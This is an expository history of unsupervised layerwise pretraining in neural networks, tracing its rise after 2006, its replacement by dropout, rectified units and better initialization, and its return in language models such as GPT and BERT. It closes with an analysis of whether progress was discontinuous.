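Krizhevsky and colleagues expected unsupervised pretraining to help AlexNet but left it out, and after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, few image researchers went back to it. The Montreal group described the 2006 method as a combination of training one layer at a time, using an unsupervised objective, and fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning remained in use, while unsupervised learning faded from image classification and later returned in language models, which train all their layers at once. Layer-by-layer training is now used mainly in research on saving memory and on unusual hardware.

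### Convolutional networks with few labels

In their 2013 review of earlier studies, Saxe and colleagues found that pretraining still sped up learning compared with well-chosen random weights, and sometimes lowered test error. But when training ran to convergence, Hessian-free optimization reached about the same training error with or without pretraining, so the only remaining optimization benefit was speed. Almost none of this evidence came from the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest.

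Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, tested pretraining on convolutional networks with rectified units, trained with momentum, dropout and altered training images. Their network for CIFAR-10 had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They pretrained the convolutional layers as autoencoders, one at a time, holding the layers below fixed. Each new layer was trained to reconstruct the original image through the decoders of the layers below it, whereas Bengio and colleagues had trained each layer to reconstruct only its own input. Paine and colleagues fixed all the biases at zero, which an earlier study had found was enough to stop such an autoencoder from copying its input.

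Pretraining always used all 50,000 training images without labels. Fine-tuning used labels for 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or all 50,000 of them, so the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images ranged from 50:1 to 1:1. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly. Apart from pretraining, the only regularizer was small random shifts of the training images.

| Labelled images | Ratio | Random start | Pretrained | Gain (points) |
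|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50:1 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 5,000 | 10:1 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 10,000 | 5:1 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 50,000 | 1:1 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

An earlier study had run the same comparison with tanh units, where pretraining added 3.22 points at 50:1 and 0.70 at 1:1. When labels were scarce, pretraining still helped rectified networks, and the gain was larger than with tanh units. With 10,000 or more labels, the choice of unit mattered far more than pretraining. Rectified networks with a random start beat pretrained tanh networks by 7.7 points at 5:1 and 4.5 points at 1:1.

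Paine and colleagues then compared pretraining with other regularizers. With 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, a network with no regularizer classified 44.3% of the test images correctly. Dropout alone added 0.59 percentage points, shifting and mirroring the images added 2.67, and pretraining added 4.09. All three together added 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Srivastava and colleagues had also found little benefit from dropout when training on a few hundred MNIST digits.

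At a 1:1 ratio, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points in this second comparison, and according to the paper's abstract, pretraining hurts when the ratio is low. The evidence for harm is weak, because a loss of 67 test images is about 1.2 standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent, and the table above shows a gain at the same ratio. With dropout and altered images, the networks trained on every label reached 86.70% without pretraining and 86.44% with it, which is no real difference. It is safer to conclude that pretraining had no reliable effect on a convolutional network when every image had a label. By then the best purely supervised networks had reached 91.78% on this task.

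The experiment changed the ratio only by removing labels, so its results cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of having few labels. A second data set, STL-10, has somewhat more unlabelled photographs, 100,000 in all. Paine and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled ones at a time, a ratio of 100:1. Pretraining raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 65.9%, although the ratio was twice as high as in the best case on CIFAR-10. Randomly changing the colours and contrast of the labelled images raised accuracy by 6.5 points without pretraining, and adding pretraining raised it by only 1.7 more. As with the distorted digits in 2010, using a programmer's knowledge of which changes leave a label correct improved accuracy more than the unlabelled images did.

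### From reconstructing text to predicting it

Text offered a much larger supply of unlabelled data, and it is hard to specify changes to a sentence that preserve its meaning. Quoc Le, who had led the billion-weight autoencoder project at Google, returned to pretraining there with Andrew Dai in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They trained an LSTM network to read a text into its hidden state and then reproduce the text from that state, and used the resulting weights as the starting weights of a text classifier. They also tried dropping the reading stage, which leaves an ordinary language model, a network that predicts each word from the words before it. Dai and Le found that adding unlabelled text improved generalization, and expected this to matter most for tasks with few labels.

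A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the idea to translation. Translation networks of that time had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Without the encoder, the decoder is a language model for the target language. The researchers therefore trained one language model in each language and used their weights to initialize the lower layers of the encoder and decoder.

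Prediction turns every word of a text into a label for the words before it. The objective is to make the actual next words as probable as possible:

$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}),$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or a piece of one) and $k$ is the length of the context. Suppose that a model gives the three actual next tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Its exponential, the perplexity, is 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens.

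### GPT and BERT

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI combined these pieces in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Their model, now known as GPT, was a transformer, a network in which every position in a text can draw directly on all the earlier positions. It had 12 layers and about 116 million weights, calculated from its layer sizes. They trained it to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books.

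For each task they then added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled examples, usually for only three passes. The fine-tuning objective kept a share of the old one:

$$L_3 = L_2 + \lambda L_1, \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

where $L_2$ is the log probability of the correct labels. Radford and colleagues found that keeping the prediction term improved generalization and sped up convergence. Fine-tuning in 2006 had no such term and was free to overwrite what pretraining had learned.

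The labelled sets ranged from about 2,500 examples to 550,000, and the book collection held roughly a billion words. GPT beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 data sets. Its largest gain in accuracy was 8.9 points, on choosing the right ending for a short story. On the largest labelled set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it gained 0.6 points. On the smallest, which has a similar task, GPT scored 56.0%, against 61.7% for an earlier system trained on several tasks together. Some of the earlier systems also used pretrained language models, so these margins do not measure the value of pretraining. A better measure comes from an experiment that transferred different numbers of pretrained layers to a task. Each extra layer improved accuracy, and transferring all of them added up to 9 points. The Montreal group had seen the same steady improvement when it pretrained more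 layers of its digit networks.

Radford and colleagues trained all 12 layers of GPT together from random weights, with one loss at the top, instead of training one layer at a time. They could do this because of techniques that had replaced layerwise pretraining. The transformer has residual connections and normalizes the activations in each layer, and they noted that the normalization made simple random starting weights sufficient. They also used dropout. Pretraining, which researchers had needed in 2006 to get a deep network to train, was by 2018 being used on deep networks that could already train without it.

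GPT's training data also supplied far more information per weight. GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on the books, or 4.2 bits of uncertainty per token. A billion words therefore supply at least 4 billion bits, about 36 per weight, compared with at most 0.2 bits of label information per weight for AlexNet. The estimate is rough, but a more precise one would still show a gap of more than a hundredfold.

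Radford and colleagues presented their method as a continuation of the earlier work. They named image classification among the first uses of unsupervised pretraining and cited the 2010 Montreal study for the finding that pretraining "acts as a regularization scheme", which improves generalization. This summarizes the study's main conclusion fairly but omits the result with 10 million labelled digits, which Erhan and colleagues had accepted as favouring an optimization effect instead. The GPT paper's argument depends little on this finding, because it rests on the abundance of unlabelled text and the scarcity of labelled examples.

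BERT, which Google researchers published a few months after GPT, is trained on a different task. About 15% of the tokens in a passage are hidden, and the network learns to restore them from the words on both sides. This is similar to the task of the 2008 denoising autoencoders. The main differences are that BERT corrupts only the input text, not the activity of hidden layers, and trains all its layers together.

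### Layer-by-layer training without pretraining

Researchers also revived greedy layerwise training without the unlabelled data. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* trained each layer with labels, which had worked poorly as pretraining on MNIST, but used this as a complete training method with no fine-tuning afterwards. With one temporary output layer on each new layer, an eight-layer network put the right category among its first five guesses for 79.7% of the ImageNet validation images, slightly more than a copy of AlexNet with all its layers trained together (79.1%). Accuracy rose from about 23% at the first layer to about 80% at the last.

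When each temporary classifier had two more hidden layers, layerwise training almost matched joint training on a stronger network, the 11-layer VGG-11. The network's first guess was right 67.6% of the time after layerwise training and 67.9% after joint training. Deeper networks were still much more accurate, and one with 152 layers and residual connections reached 78.3%. The practical advantage of layerwise training was that it used less memory. Backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error signal returns, whereas layerwise training stores only the activity of the layer it is working on. On CIFAR-10, joint training of the same network used five times as much graphics memory and reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for layerwise training.

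The same trade-off appears in work on language models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) split transformers into two or four blocks and gave each block its own temporary output network and its own loss. The blocks train at the same time, but no error signal passes between them, so loosely connected machines could each hold one block without exchanging gradients. The table gives the increase in loss on new text compared with ordinary joint training. Joint training's loss was 2.771 nats per token for a model in the 125-million-weight class and 2.418 for one in the 400-million-weight class.

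| Blocks | Temporary network on each block | Extra loss, smaller model | Extra loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple feedforward layer | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| 2 | Best design | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| 4 | Simple feedforward layer | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| 4 | Best design | 0.074 | 0.062 |

The best design adds a transformer layer to each temporary network and makes the first block predict two tokens ahead instead of one. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one, with more text, lowered the loss by 0.353 nats, and splitting the larger model into four blocks lost about a sixth of that gain. The split cut the memory needed by the most heavily loaded machine from 29.2 gigabytes to 15.8, but the temporary networks added 48% to the training computation. Moon and colleagues trained only one model per setting and none above 400 million weights.

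They also found where the loss comes from. In the four-block models, the first block alone predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack. Each block had learned to predict by itself and did little to prepare features for the blocks above. Bengio and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2006 for why pretraining with labels fell short. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that the later blocks of a video network stop improving when each block has its own reconstruction task.

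Wider layers may make layerwise training competitive with joint training. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, came closest to the 2006 procedure. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, and froze each before training the next. The networks learned to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar codes, and each CIFAR-10 test image was then labelled by the training images with the most similar codes. In four-layer networks of ordinary width, joint training won clearly. At 32 times that width, layerwise training won in all three runs, partly because the joint networks got worse late in training. In one pair of runs, the joint network peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%, while the layerwise one peaked at 78.29% and stayed near there. Widening eight-layer networks also narrowed the gap,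 but layerwise training never overtook joint training. A method that needs such wide layers in four-layer networks is a poor fit for models with dozens of layers.

Other recent work uses layerwise schedules where they suit the hardware. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026) trains strictly one layer after another on simulated chips that store weights as physical quantities, so each array of weights is written in only one phase and only read after that. *LocalProp* (2026) saves memory by updating one block of the network at each step, in rotation. None of this work has displaced joint training for large models.

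### How much rests on pretraining in 2026

Current language models are built on joint pretraining on text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the many methods behind modern AI are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code, measured after pretraining and before any later training.

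In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 of those models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between some of the models, which can shift the scores. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that such problems explain the change of slope.

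In the same data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although almost three years separated them, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. This modern counterpart of fine-tuning includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Hinton had described layerwise pretraining and gentle backpropagation in similar terms.

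Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of the split for models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity and found that newer ones still scored higher. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the recent improvement in open models came from something other than a better predictor. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

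## Whether progress was continuous while the technique was replaced

Between 2006 and 2014, researchers adopted layerwise pretraining and then mostly dropped it. Whether progress was continuous over those years depends on the measure. The error on a fixed benchmark can fall smoothly while the method behind it changes completely. The technique most researchers use can change within a year or over a decade. Their beliefs, and the money and effort that follow, can shift sharply after a result that barely changed the error.

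### Error rates with pretraining and after it

For eight tasks, the table lists the best earlier result, the result with layerwise pretraining, and a later result without it. The autoencoder figures are average squared errors per test image, and the rest are error rates. Each cut is the reduction as a percentage of the previous figure. For example, on MNIST without knowledge of the pixel layout, going from 1.51% to 1.25% is a 17% cut (0.26/1.51).

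| Task | Best before | With pretraining | Cut | Later, without it | Further cut | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no knowledge of layout | 1.51% | 1.25% (2006) | 17% | 0.95% (2014) | 24% | 8 |
| MNIST, distorted digits | 0.40% | 0.39% (2006) | 2.5% | 0.35% (2010) | 10% | 4 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 13.87 | 3.00 (2006) | 78% | 2.55 (2010) | 15% | 4 |
| Autoencoder, curves | 5.90 | 1.44 (2006) | 76% | 0.20 (2010) | 86% | 4 |
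| TIMIT phones | 24.4% | 23.0% (2009) | 6% | 20.8% (2013) | 10% | 4 |
| NORB, cluttered | 23.6% | 18.8% (2010) | 20% | 16.4% (2011) | 13% | 1 |
| Switchboard words | 23.6% | 17.1% (2011) | 28% | 17.4% (2011) | −2% | 0 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 25.8% | none | – | 16.4% (2012) | 36% | – |

The baseline in the "Best before" column varies by row. For MNIST it is the best earlier neural network. Compared with the support vector machine's 1.4% error, the deep belief net's reduction in error is only 11%. For the autoencoders the baseline is principal component analysis, which used 18 numbers to represent each curve while the network used six. For NORB it is the same network trained from random initial weights.

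Only the Switchboard row compares like with like throughout. Seide and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network on the same speech and changed only the starting weights. The pretrained network beat the Gaussian mixtures by 6.5 points, and pretraining accounted for 0.3 of those points, about a twentieth.

In the other rows, something else changed along with the pretraining. Martens ran the 2006 autoencoder recipe for longer and got errors of 0.82 on curves and 2.61 on digits. Relative to those errors, the later reductions are 76% and 2%. The 2013 TIMIT network took a better description of the spectrum as input, and a pretrained network with such an input had already reached an error of 20.7%. The later NORB network had rectified units. Nair and Hinton's pretrained network with the same kind of unit had an error of 15.2%, so by that comparison dropping pretraining made the result 8%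 worse. The differences on distorted digits are one and four test images, which is noise.

The falls look smooth partly because a table of records can only show improvement, and researchers seldom abandon a method until another does about as well. The lack of a setback when the technique was replaced is therefore weak evidence of continuity. The size of each step relative to the progress before it is more informative.

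### Years of progress at the previous rate

AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions about the future of AI, has a simple measure for this. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a break in years:

$$D = \frac{\text{progress since the last data point}}{\text{previous progress per year}} - \text{years since the last data point}.$$

Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been growing by two a year, and a new invention raises it to 800 today. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in five years, so $D$ is 95. The group calls a break substantial if $D$ is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. Calculating $D$ requires at least two earlier data points, since otherwise there is no rate to compare with.

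ImageNet barely meets that condition. The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, before AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three, four or six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on the scale used.

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Break (years) |
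|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The group prefers the last two scales, because cutting an error from 50% to 49% is easier than halving one of 2%.

By this measure AlexNet was not a substantial break, but the test was hard to pass. On the plain error scale, a ten-year break in 2012 would have required 11 years of progress at 2.4 points a year. That is a fall of 26.4 points, which is impossible from a starting error of 25.8%. On the logarithmic scale AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7%, and on the reciprocal scale 13.3%. The result also depends heavily on a single earlier step, the improvement from 2010 to 2011. If the 2011 winner had done one point worse, the break on the error scale would be 6.4 years instead of 2.9, and if it had done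 one point better, 1.5 years. Without AlexNet, the winning error in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) found at least one substantial break in 20 of the 38 trends it covers. Nuclear weapons, for instance, raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs had no substantial break between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain breaks, so 20 in 38 is a loose upper bound on how common breaks are in trends generally.

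The measure can also be applied to MNIST without knowledge of the pixel layout, where pretrained networks set records of 1.25% error in 2006, 0.96% in 2009 with a deep Boltzmann machine, and 0.79% in 2012, when the Toronto group added dropout. From 2006 to 2009 the error fell by 0.097 points a year. At that rate the next 0.17 points would have taken 1.8 years, but they took three, so the 2012 record came 1.2 years late. If progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error, it came 0.2 years late. The last improvement is only 17 test images, about 1.3 standard errors, so the exact delays mean little. Still, nothing suggests that dropout caused a jump in the record, though it did improve how well a network could do without pretraining.

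The deep belief net cannot be measured this way, because the only dated series of results in the 2006 comparison is its own. Speech recognition has the same problem, because there is only one figure for the old system in each case. METR's 2026 analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss found a steeper slope instead of a single jump, and AI Impacts would treat that slope as a new trend from its third data point.

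### How fast the technique and the beliefs changed

In the ImageNet contest, the technique changed much more abruptly than the error rate. According to *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that plots benchmark results, one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did the following year. However, those teams were replacing hand-designed image features, not unsupervised pretraining, which the deep networks they adopted did not use.

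Within deep learning, the decline of pretraining took about five years. The Swiss group trained networks on distorted digits without it in 2010. Seide and colleagues found in 2011 that it barely helped deep networks on Switchboard, but Google put pretrained speech recognizers into production the next year. On MNIST, networks trained from random weights matched the pretrained deep belief net only with dropout. In 2016, the textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville called unsupervised pretraining "largely abandoned" outside language processing, as quoted by Machine Learning Mastery.

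Unsupervised pretraining remained useful for some tasks after its general decline. *Representation Learning*, the chapter on pretraining in that textbook, mentions two international transfer-learning competitions in 2011 that entrants won with unsupervised pretraining, when the target task had between a handful and a few dozen labelled examples per class. The chapter also cites a 2015 study of chemical activity by Ma and colleagues, in which pretraining was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many individual tasks.

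One replacement kept the unsupervised objective and dropped only the separate training stages. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* (2015) describes a network that learns to classify and reconstruct at the same time, using backpropagation to minimize the sum of the two losses. The network improved the record on MNIST for methods that don't use the layout of the pixels. The best result on pretraining's first benchmark therefore still came from a method that learned from the inputs as well as the labels, nine years after the deep belief net.

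Changes in researchers' beliefs are harder to date. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says that training dense networks of many layers "seemed out of reach" to many researchers before the 2000s. Hinton said in his Nobel lecture that RBMs took the field from thinking deep networks would never work to seeing that they could work rather easily. Both accounts are recollections, and Hinton has the most to gain from his. The 2006 paper by Bengio and colleagues is better evidence of the earlier pessimism because they wrote it at the time.

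Beliefs about deep networks changed more than the drop in error justified. Chance could easily explain the deep belief net's lead over the support vector machine, but people were impressed that a fully connected network with three hidden layers had trained well at all. The field had been too pessimistic about such networks before 2006. After that, many researchers wrongly concluded that the networks needed pretraining, and part of the apparent revolution of 2010 to 2012 was the correction of that mistake.

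### Hinton's enzymes

On the last slide about RBMs in his Nobel lecture, Hinton wrote that stacked RBMs were "like an enzyme" because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning and were no longer needed afterward. In the spoken version he called them "historical enzymes".

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without changing where it ends or becoming part of the product. Taken strictly, the comparison with RBMs has three implications that can be checked against the cases: deep learning would have arrived without RBMs, only later; networks trained by the newer methods should do as well as pretrained ones; and nothing from RBMs should remain in the newer methods.

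The second claim holds for large labelled tasks such as Switchboard, and the Nobel Committee likewise writes that other methods later achieved the same performance. The claim fails where labels are scarce. Pretraining cut the error of Glorot and colleagues' restaurant-review network by at least a tenth, and changing the type of unit did not close that gap.

RBMs also influenced later networks. Rectified units entered the Toronto group's networks as a type of RBM hidden unit and remained in AlexNet. Fine-tuning and learning from unlabelled data also survived, in language models. The comparison works best when limited to the RBM and training one layer at a time.

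The RBM was not essential even during the transition. Hinton said in the lecture that his laboratory, Bengio's and Yann LeCun's all pretrained their networks with stacks of RBMs. But Bengio's group in Montreal was already using autoencoders in 2006, with results almost as good, and LeCun's group in New York used sparse codes. If any technique helped bring about the transition, it was layerwise pretraining in general.

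### Schmidhuber's two transitions

Schmidhuber (2019) gives a different account, in which his own group adopted unsupervised pretraining and then replaced it 15 years earlier. In *Deep Learning*, an essay on his laboratory's work of 1990 and 1991 that he has updated several times, he claims that his stack of recurrent networks was the first very deep learner, that it relied on unsupervised pretraining, and that the supervised LSTM network soon made the pretraining unnecessary. He says the same shift then took place in feedforward networks between 2006 and 2010, and that his laboratory again played a central part.

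The dates are well supported. *Five Months in Munich*, an outside appraisal by Andreas Maier, traces the idea to a technical report of 30 April 1991. Whether it was the first of its kind depends on the definition. *Representation Learning* traces the practice of training layers one at a time with unsupervised criteria back at least to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, which the chapter dates to 1975. Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with the first working learning algorithm for deep feedforward networks, in 1965, and mentions an eight-layer network of theirs from a 1971 paper. His claim for 1991 concerns much greater depth, more than 1,000 successive stages of computation.

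He also holds that the 2006 justification was essentially his own. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complained that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review described their pretraining without making clear how similar it was, "in spirit and justification", to his earlier work. His argument is that each network in his stack shortens the description of what the network below passes to it. A model that gives an event probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an item predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit and an item predicted with probability 0.99 takes 0.014.

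The 2006 proof fits this description, because once the first RBM is frozen, raising the bound means finding a shorter code for the activity of the first hidden layer. So Schmidhuber is right about the principle, but the methods differ in important ways. His lower network passes up only what it failed to predict, while an RBM passes up a pattern of activity for every image. The 2006 method then fine-tuned the whole stack jointly. Schmidhuber instead trained the lower network to imitate the higher one while still doing its own task, until a single network could do the work of the stack. Researchers now call this distillation.

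Schmidhuber's account of the later replacement is strongest for recurrent networks. The LSTM network matched his pretrained stack without any unsupervised stage and, as he wrote in 2013, also learned tasks that the stack could not. For feedforward networks, the 2010 result on distorted digits is less conclusive than he suggests, because his group never trained a pretrained version for comparison. Better evidence came from his group's supervised convolutional network, DanNet, which won four image-recognition competitions in a row between 15 May 2011 and 10 September 2012, before AlexNet's win. DanNet used no unsupervised pretraining and came from a laboratory outside the groups that had popularized the technique.

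Schmidhuber writes that the supervised successes did not end unsupervised learning, and he points to pretrained language models.

### Labelled data and computing power

A third explanation gives the training method a smaller role. On this view, deep networks needed large labelled data sets and fast hardware, and pretraining was a stopgap until both were available. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, worked on it for more than two years despite colleagues' doubts. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said. ImageNet attracted little attention in the first couple of years after its release in 2009.

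If this explanation is right, pretraining should lose its advantage as labels accumulate, and in most of the experiments it did. It would also explain why pretraining a deep network cut the error by a full point with three hours of TIMIT speech but by only 0.3 points with 309 hours of telephone calls. A 2015 draft of *Representation Learning* likewise credits pretraining with notable gains "at least for the small kinds of datasets" that the early papers used.

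Labelled data alone cannot be the explanation, though. Microsoft's best Gaussian-mixture system for Switchboard had trained on nearly seven times as much speech as the deep network that replaced it. Speech groups had the data but were not using it to train networks with seven hidden layers. Computing power was probably part of the reason. On an ordinary processor, the Swiss group's largest network would have taken more than six months to train, and few researchers would have spent that long on an experiment they expected to fail.

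A practitioner's comment in FastML's *deep learning these days* suggests why the explanations are hard to tell apart. Pretraining was meant to solve vanishing gradients and overfitting, and by the time of the comment rectified units solved the first and dropout the second. Scaled starting weights also help with vanishing gradients, and more labelled data also helps with overfitting. If this account is right, pretraining should have disappeared first from tasks where overfitting was a minor problem and last from tasks with few labels.

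Pretraining was replaced gradually, one problem at a time. In 2011 it lost most of its value on Switchboard and on the two largest of Glorot and colleagues' image sets. On MNIST, the gap between networks with and without pretraining narrowed only after dropout, and on the restaurant reviews it never closed.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Convolutional and LSTM networks are the best evidence that deep learning did not depend on pretraining. Both were trained from random weights in the 1990s, and according to the Nobel Committee for Physics, several American banks used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits on cheques from the mid-1990s. Getting from there to DanNet required graphics cards, distorted or shifted images, and patience, none of which came from RBM research.

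Several of the methods that replaced pretraining came from people who were studying it. The table shows where each came from and whether it had another source.

| Replacement | Connection with pretraining | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Long training on distorted digits, 2010 | The pretrained networks' results were the ones to beat | Simard and colleagues' distortions, 2003 |
| Scaled starting weights, 2010 | Glorot and Bengio wanted to know why random starts did worse | Hochreiter's analysis of vanishing gradients, 1991 |
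| Rectified units, 2010 | Nair and Hinton derived them from RBM units | Rectified filter outputs in convolutional networks, 2009 |
| Hessian-free optimization and momentum, 2010 to 2013 | The test problems were the 2006 autoencoders | Numerical optimization, including Polyak's work of 1964 |
| Building up layers with labels, 2011 | Seide and colleagues wanted a substitute for RBMs | Cascade-correlation, 1990 |
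| Dropout, 2012 | It came from Hinton's group and resembles denoising | Averaging the predictions of many networks |

In every row, pretraining supplied a motive or a benchmark for the replacement, and in two or three rows it supplied the idea itself. But each replacement also has a source outside pretraining research, though the one for rectified units is weak, because the New York study of 2009 was partly about pretrained filters. Momentum had been available for more than 40 years. Pretraining's contribution seems to have been proof that good weights for deep networks existed. Someone whose deep network failed in 2004 could not tell whether the network or the training was at fault. After 2006, the same failure was clearly a problem with the training, and a doctoral student could justify spending several years on it.

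That argument is plausible but has a weakness. Most people working on deep fully connected networks between 2006 and 2012 were working on pretraining, so almost any improvement to such networks would have come from them. The common descent of the replacements therefore shows that work on pretraining led to them, but not that nobody else would have found them. If Hinton's group reached the idea of pretraining independently of Schmidhuber's 1991 stack, then two groups arrived at much the same principle 15 years apart, which suggests that the discovery of pretraining itself did not depend on one group.

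The MNIST records give a rough estimate of how much time pretraining saved on one task. Among networks that did not use the layout of the pixels, pretrained ones reached 0.96% error in 2009, and the best one with a random start reached 0.95% five years later, in the 2014 dropout study. On Switchboard the same calculation gives no delay, because a single paper reported both networks and the one with a random start was within 0.3 points of the pretrained one. Five years could be an underestimate, since the later MNIST network used rectified units and dropout, which researchers might have found later without the work on pretraining. It could also be an overestimate, because few people tried to train deep networks from random weights between 2006 and 2010, so that method fell behind.
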